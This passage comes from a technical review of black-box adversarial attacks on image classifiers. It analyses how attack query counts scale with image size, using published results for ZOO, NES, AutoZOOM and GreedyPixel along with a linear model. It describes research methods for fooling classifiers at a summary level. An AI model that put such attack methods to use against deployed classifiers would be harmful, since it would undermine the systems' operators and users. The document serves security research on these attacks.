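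One classifier tested by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues seems closer to this second case. It uses CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and resizes every image to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from the nearest old ones. Going from 256 to 400 pixels a side increases d by a factor of 2.4. Without a defence, the mean squared change needed fell by factors of 1.8 to 2.6 on the three tasks. The predicted fall is a factor of 2.4 if resizing keeps one pixel per block, and there is no predicted fall if it averages the pixels evenly. The comparison is rough because the researchers trained the final layers separately for each size.

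### Which noise model fits a classifier?

The settings from the first section correspond to different kinds of service:

| What the service returns | Setting | Does repeating a query help? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision scores, no randomness | Exact values | No |
| Rounded scores, no randomness | Exact values with a fixed error at each point | No |
| Scores with fresh randomness for every image | Independent noise | Yes, averaging reduces the error |
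| Scores for two images with the same random draw | Paired values | Yes, if each repetition uses a new draw |

An ordinary trained classifier belongs in the first row, so the lower bounds for noisy values don't apply to it.

Rounding forces the attacker to compare images that are further apart. In the linear model with an ℓ2 budget, let N = d/s² be the number of directions that an attack needs with exact scores. Moving the full distance τ along a random direction typically changes the loss by

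τ‖g‖/√d = sℓ/√d = ℓ/√N.

With ℓ = 0.9 and N = 3,333, the typical change is about 0.016. Comparing two losses involves four scores, so rounding to four decimal places causes an error of at most 0.0002, which is harmless. Rounding to two decimal places can cause an error of 0.02, which is larger than the typical change. Only the final image has to stay within the budget, so the attacker may query images outside it to get larger differences, but the linear model is less reliable there.

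Some classifiers add fresh random noise to each submitted image as a defence. Suppose this gives every measured loss an independent error with standard deviation σ, and the attacker compares pairs of images at distance τ on opposite sides of the original. The variance of the error in a measured slope is then Nσ²/(2ℓ²) times the typical squared slope. The attack needs about

**N + N²σ²/(2ℓ²)**

pairs, if s is well above 1. With ℓ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, that is about 72,000 pairs for N = 3,333 and 5.6 million for N = 30,000. The second term is quadratic in N, just as independent noise turns d into d² in the worst-case bounds. But if s grows as √d, N stays constant, and even an attack on a randomized classifier needs no more queries for a larger image.

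## Do measured attack query counts grow with the number of pixels?

Measured query counts grow with image size, but for most attacks they grow much more slowly than d, the number of input values. One attack that uses random directions needed an average of 4,910 queries for images with 3,072 input values and 24,780 for images with 268,203. That is 5 times as many queries for 87 times as many input values, or growth of about d^0.36. Most of the other comparisons below give exponents between 0.2 and 0.7, but they also change the classifier and the number of labels.

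### From small images to photographs

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated the slope for one input at a time, using two queries for each. Inception-v3, which classifies 299 × 299 colour photographs from ImageNet, has 268,203 inputs, so measuring every slope once would take 536,406 queries. *ZOO* instead searched for a change on a 32 × 32 colour grid and enlarged it to the size of the image. With at most 384,000 queries per image, the attack fooled the classifier on 88.9% of 150 photographs.

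Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used random Gaussian directions in the full space in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), averages slopes from symmetric pairs of queries, then moves every input a fixed distance according to the sign of its estimated slope. The attacks were targeted, meaning the classifier had to give one particular wrong label. The revised version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), reports a median of 11,550 queries on ImageNet.

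Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, combined random directions with a smaller search grid. Their attack enlarges each change to the size of the image, either by ordinary image resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from a compressed form. They also ran ZOO on the same grids, so the query counts for the two methods are directly comparable.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) changes one pixel at a time. It tries all eight ways of raising or lowering the three colour values and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. A second network, which the attacker can inspect, determines the order in which it tries the pixels.

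In the table, τ is the limit on the change to each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. ZOO and AutoZOOM have no fixed limit but penalize large changes.

| Attack | Images | d | Success | Mean queries | Queries divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, any wrong label | MNIST | 784 | 100% | 7,857 | 10 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100% | 3,958 | 1.3 |
| | ImageNet | 268,203 | 94% | 271,628 | 1.0 |
| AutoZOOM with resizing, any wrong label | MNIST | 784 | 100% | 99 | 0.13 |
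| | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100% | 86 | 0.028 |
| | ImageNet | 268,203 | 100% | 1,695 | 0.0063 |
| NES, targeted, τ = 0.05 | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 99.6% | 4,910 | 1.6 |
| | ImageNet | 268,203 | 99.2% | 24,780 | 0.092 |
| GreedyPixel, any wrong label, τ = 4/255 | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100% | 1,997 | 0.65 |
| | ImageNet | 150,528 | 60% | 13,152 | 0.087 |
| GreedyPixel, any wrong label, no limit | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100% | 318 | 0.10 |
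| | ImageNet | 150,528 | 99.9% | 980 | 0.0065 |

For every attack, the query count grows more slowly than d, so the last column falls each time the images get larger. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the counts grow as d^0.95 for ZOO, d^0.67 for AutoZOOM, d^0.36 for NES and d^0.29 for GreedyPixel without a limit. With the limit, GreedyPixel's exponent is 0.48, but the true growth is probably faster because the attack failed on 40% of the ImageNet photographs within its cap of 20,000 queries.

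The size of AutoZOOM's search grid predicts its query counts much better than the size of the image does. The grids have 196 variables for MNIST, 192 for CIFAR-10 and 3,072 for ImageNet, and the attack used 0.50, 0.45 and 0.55 queries per grid variable, respectively. This looks like the linear growth in the theorems, but in the number of variables searched rather than the number of pixels. However, the first two grids are almost the same size, so the data effectively cover only two grid sizes.

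### How accurate must the gradient estimate be?

An attack can succeed with a very poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this by giving the attacker the correct sign of the gradient for some input values and random signs for the rest. The attacker then changed every input value by 0.05 in a single step. With correct signs for a random 20% of the values, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

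The random signs cancel on average, so in the linear model from the previous section this step achieves only a fifth of the white-box gain. Measuring 20% of the slopes individually would take more than 53,000 queries. Querying along random directions would achieve the same gain with d/25 queries, or about 10,700.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019). Correct signs for the 30% of input coordinates with the steepest slopes were enough to fool the classifier on about 70% of the images in each dataset. If the slopes are roughly Gaussian, these coordinates account for about 58% of the possible gain.

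Taken alone, the result suggests that the query count grows linearly with d, because measuring a fixed share of the slopes takes a number of queries proportional to d. But it doesn't show that 30% is the smallest share that works for each collection, and the share needed also depends on the perturbation budget.

### What an attacker can know in advance

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that NES is nearly equivalent to projecting the gradient onto the measured directions, so an attacker needs some advance knowledge of the gradient to do much better. They found two useful regularities:

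- **Successive gradients are similar.** Along the path of an NES attack, the cosine of the angle between one gradient and the next was typically about 0.9. The gradients were still correlated when a single step was as long as a typical total budget.
- **Neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.** Replacing the slopes in each square tile of pixels with their average left a vector that still pointed in roughly the same direction as the gradient.

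The gradients weren't sparse in the pixels or in two other standard representations of images, so compressed-sensing methods for sparse gradients offer little help here.

Their attack carries an estimate of the gradient from one step to the next. Each step perturbs this estimate in a random direction and its opposite, uses two queries to test which perturbed estimate raises the classifier's loss more, and adjusts the estimate accordingly. It then moves the image along the new estimate. A second version of the attack also gives all pixels in each 6 × 6 tile the same value, which reduces the number of variables 36-fold, to about 7,500.

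The next table shows the results for Inception-v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries. The query counts are means over the images on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | Queries, ℓ∞ budget | Failures | Queries, ℓ2 budget | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Reusing past gradients | 1,214 | 11.6% | 2,421 | 30.4% |
| Reusing past gradients, with tiles | 703 | 4.6% | 999 | 15.5% |

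Together, the two kinds of advance knowledge reduced the number of queries by a factor of 2.5 under the ℓ∞ budget and 2.9 under the ℓ2 budget. (The text of the paper gives a factor of 5 for the ℓ2 budget, which doesn't match its table.)

### Fewer variables on the same classifier

The last two rows of that table test the effect of dimension more cleanly than a comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because they use the same classifier and photographs. Searching 36 times fewer variables reduced the query count by a factor of only 1.7 under the ℓ∞ budget and 2.4 under the ℓ2 budget. Query counts therefore grew as about d^0.15 and d^0.25, where d now stands for the number of variables searched. The true reductions are probably somewhat larger, because the tiled version also failed less often.

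The linear model helps explain why the savings are so small. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its tiled version. Using tiles of k × k pixels divides the number of search variables by k², but it also reduces the available white-box gain to c times its full value. The number of directions needed therefore falls by a factor of k²c². If neighbouring slopes were unrelated, c would be about 1/k and tiling would save nothing. With k = 6, a 2.4-fold saving corresponds to c ≈ 0.26, compared with 0.17 for unrelated slopes.

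Tu and colleagues also compared two search sizes on the same classifier. Their targeted attack searched over either every input value or the autoencoder's smaller grid.

| Images | Reduction in variables | Reduction in queries | Implied power of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-fold | 1.5- to 1.7-fold | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16-fold | 1.5- to 1.7-fold | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 87-fold | at least 20-fold | at least 0.67 |

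The ImageNet figure is a lower bound because the full-size search did not succeed within 200,000 queries. The number of inputs can't fully explain this failure. NES also searched all 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3 and succeeded on 99.2% of its targets with a mean of 24,780 queries, although under a different limit on changes to the image. AutoZOOM's step rule or its penalty on large changes may work poorly in the full space. The autoencoder also adds information about images, so its benefit doesn't come only from having fewer variables.

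In other experiments, restricting the search reduced query counts only slightly or not at all. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) restricted existing attacks to low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the image, and reduced their query count by 9.6% on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a low-frequency search on CIFAR-10 took 353 queries, slightly more than the 322 for a search over individual pixels.

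Small images have fewer redundant directions to remove. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), a white-box attack on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all frequencies, and on 26.5% when it could use only the lowest 4 of 32 frequencies along each image axis.

### How well does the linear model predict the counts?

The linear model predicts that an attack needs about d/s² random directions, where s is the ratio of the budget to the smallest budget a white-box attack would need. Published white-box results make it possible to estimate s. Let ρ be the smallest ℓ2 change with which a white-box attack succeeds. With a limit of τ on each input and a gradient whose entries look Gaussian, s is about 0.8τ√d/ρ, so

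d/s² ≈ 1.6ρ²/τ².

The dimension cancels. For a fixed τ, the predicted count depends on image size only through ρ.

Chen and colleagues report average white-box distances of 0.180 on CIFAR-10 and 0.373 on ImageNet for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. With τ = 0.05, these distances give about 20 and 87 directions. The predicted count therefore grows by a factor of 4.3, or as d^0.33, close to the observed d^0.36 for NES. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the NES attacks were targeted and these distances come from untargeted attacks.

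The predicted counts themselves are much too low. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the white-box distance is 0.380, which gives about 91 directions. NES uses two queries per direction, so it should need about 180 queries, but the measured mean is 4,910. For ImageNet attacks that accept any wrong label, NES should need about 175 queries if the limit is again 0.05, but it used 1,735 on the images where it succeeded.

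Part of the gap comes from NES's step size and the number of queries it makes per step. In the ImageNet experiment, it made 100 queries before each step and moved each input by 0.01 per step, so reaching a limit of 0.05 takes at least 500 queries. A few difficult images can also raise the mean a lot, and real classifiers are not linear over the distances these attacks cover.

### What else changes along with image size

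Comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet change several things at once, and some of them affect query counts as much as image size does.

The attacker's goal and the number of labels can also affect the query count. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM with resizing needed 14,229 queries for a targeted attack, 8.4 times as many as the 1,695 it needed for an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. ImageNet has 1,000 labels and CIFAR-10 has 10. More labels give an untargeted attacker more ways to succeed, but a randomly chosen target may be much less plausible for the photograph.

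Query counts can differ between classifiers even when the image size is the same. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 both normally take 224 × 224 images, but under the ℓ∞ budget in *Prior Convictions*, NES needed 1,397 queries on ResNet-50 and 764 on VGG-16, with nearly equal failure rates. An attack may also suit one type of network better than another. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) finds that the starting pattern of Square Attack, a random-search method designed for convolutional networks, works poorly on vision transformers.

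NES limits the change to each pixel, so it allows a larger total change on a larger image, while AutoZOOM penalizes the total change. AutoZOOM's first successful images had about 21 times less distortion per pixel on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This may be one reason its query counts grow faster than those of NES.

**Failed attacks and query caps.** Averages over successful attacks leave out the hardest images. When Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry made NES reuse past gradients, its average query count over all successes under the ℓ∞ budget rose from 1,735 to 1,781 because the new version also succeeded on harder images. On the images that plain NES could handle, the new version needed fewer queries. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the cap, gives averages of about 3,570 for plain NES and 2,740 for the new version.

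### What slope does the evidence support?

The results show that not every attack needs queries in proportion to the number of pixels. For attacks that use random directions or exploit the structure of images, the results are consistent with query counts growing as the number of pixels raised to a power of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, and about one third is a reasonable central guess. Growth is nearly linear for ZOO, which measures slopes one at a time. The experiments can't rule out that image size has no effect of its own, because ImageNet's harder photographs and larger number of labels could account for a fivefold increase.

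Recent work has done little to narrow this range. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 29 query-based attacks but tests them only on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Papers on new general-purpose optimizers often use even smaller images. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) uses MNIST for its attack experiment, and *GRAPE* (2026) uses problems with 784 and 1,024 variables.

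Newer attacks on photographs often search a smaller space instead of the pixels. The reinforcement-learning attack searches a 32 × 32 grid and enlarges the result, as ZOO did nine years earlier. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies NES and similar methods to the compressed representation inside an image generator. With 120 queries per active step, its strongest versions reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to between 12% and 14%. It doesn't limit the change to each pixel, so its results aren't comparable with those above.

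A colour image of one million pixels has 11 times as many inputs as Inception-v3 accepts. For a classifier that used all of them, the 1,735 queries that NES needed would rise to about 2,800 if query counts grew as the 0.2 power of the number of inputs, about 9,400 if they grew as the 0.7 power, and 19,400 if they grew proportionally. These are extrapolations, since the largest images in the experiments above have 268,203 inputs.
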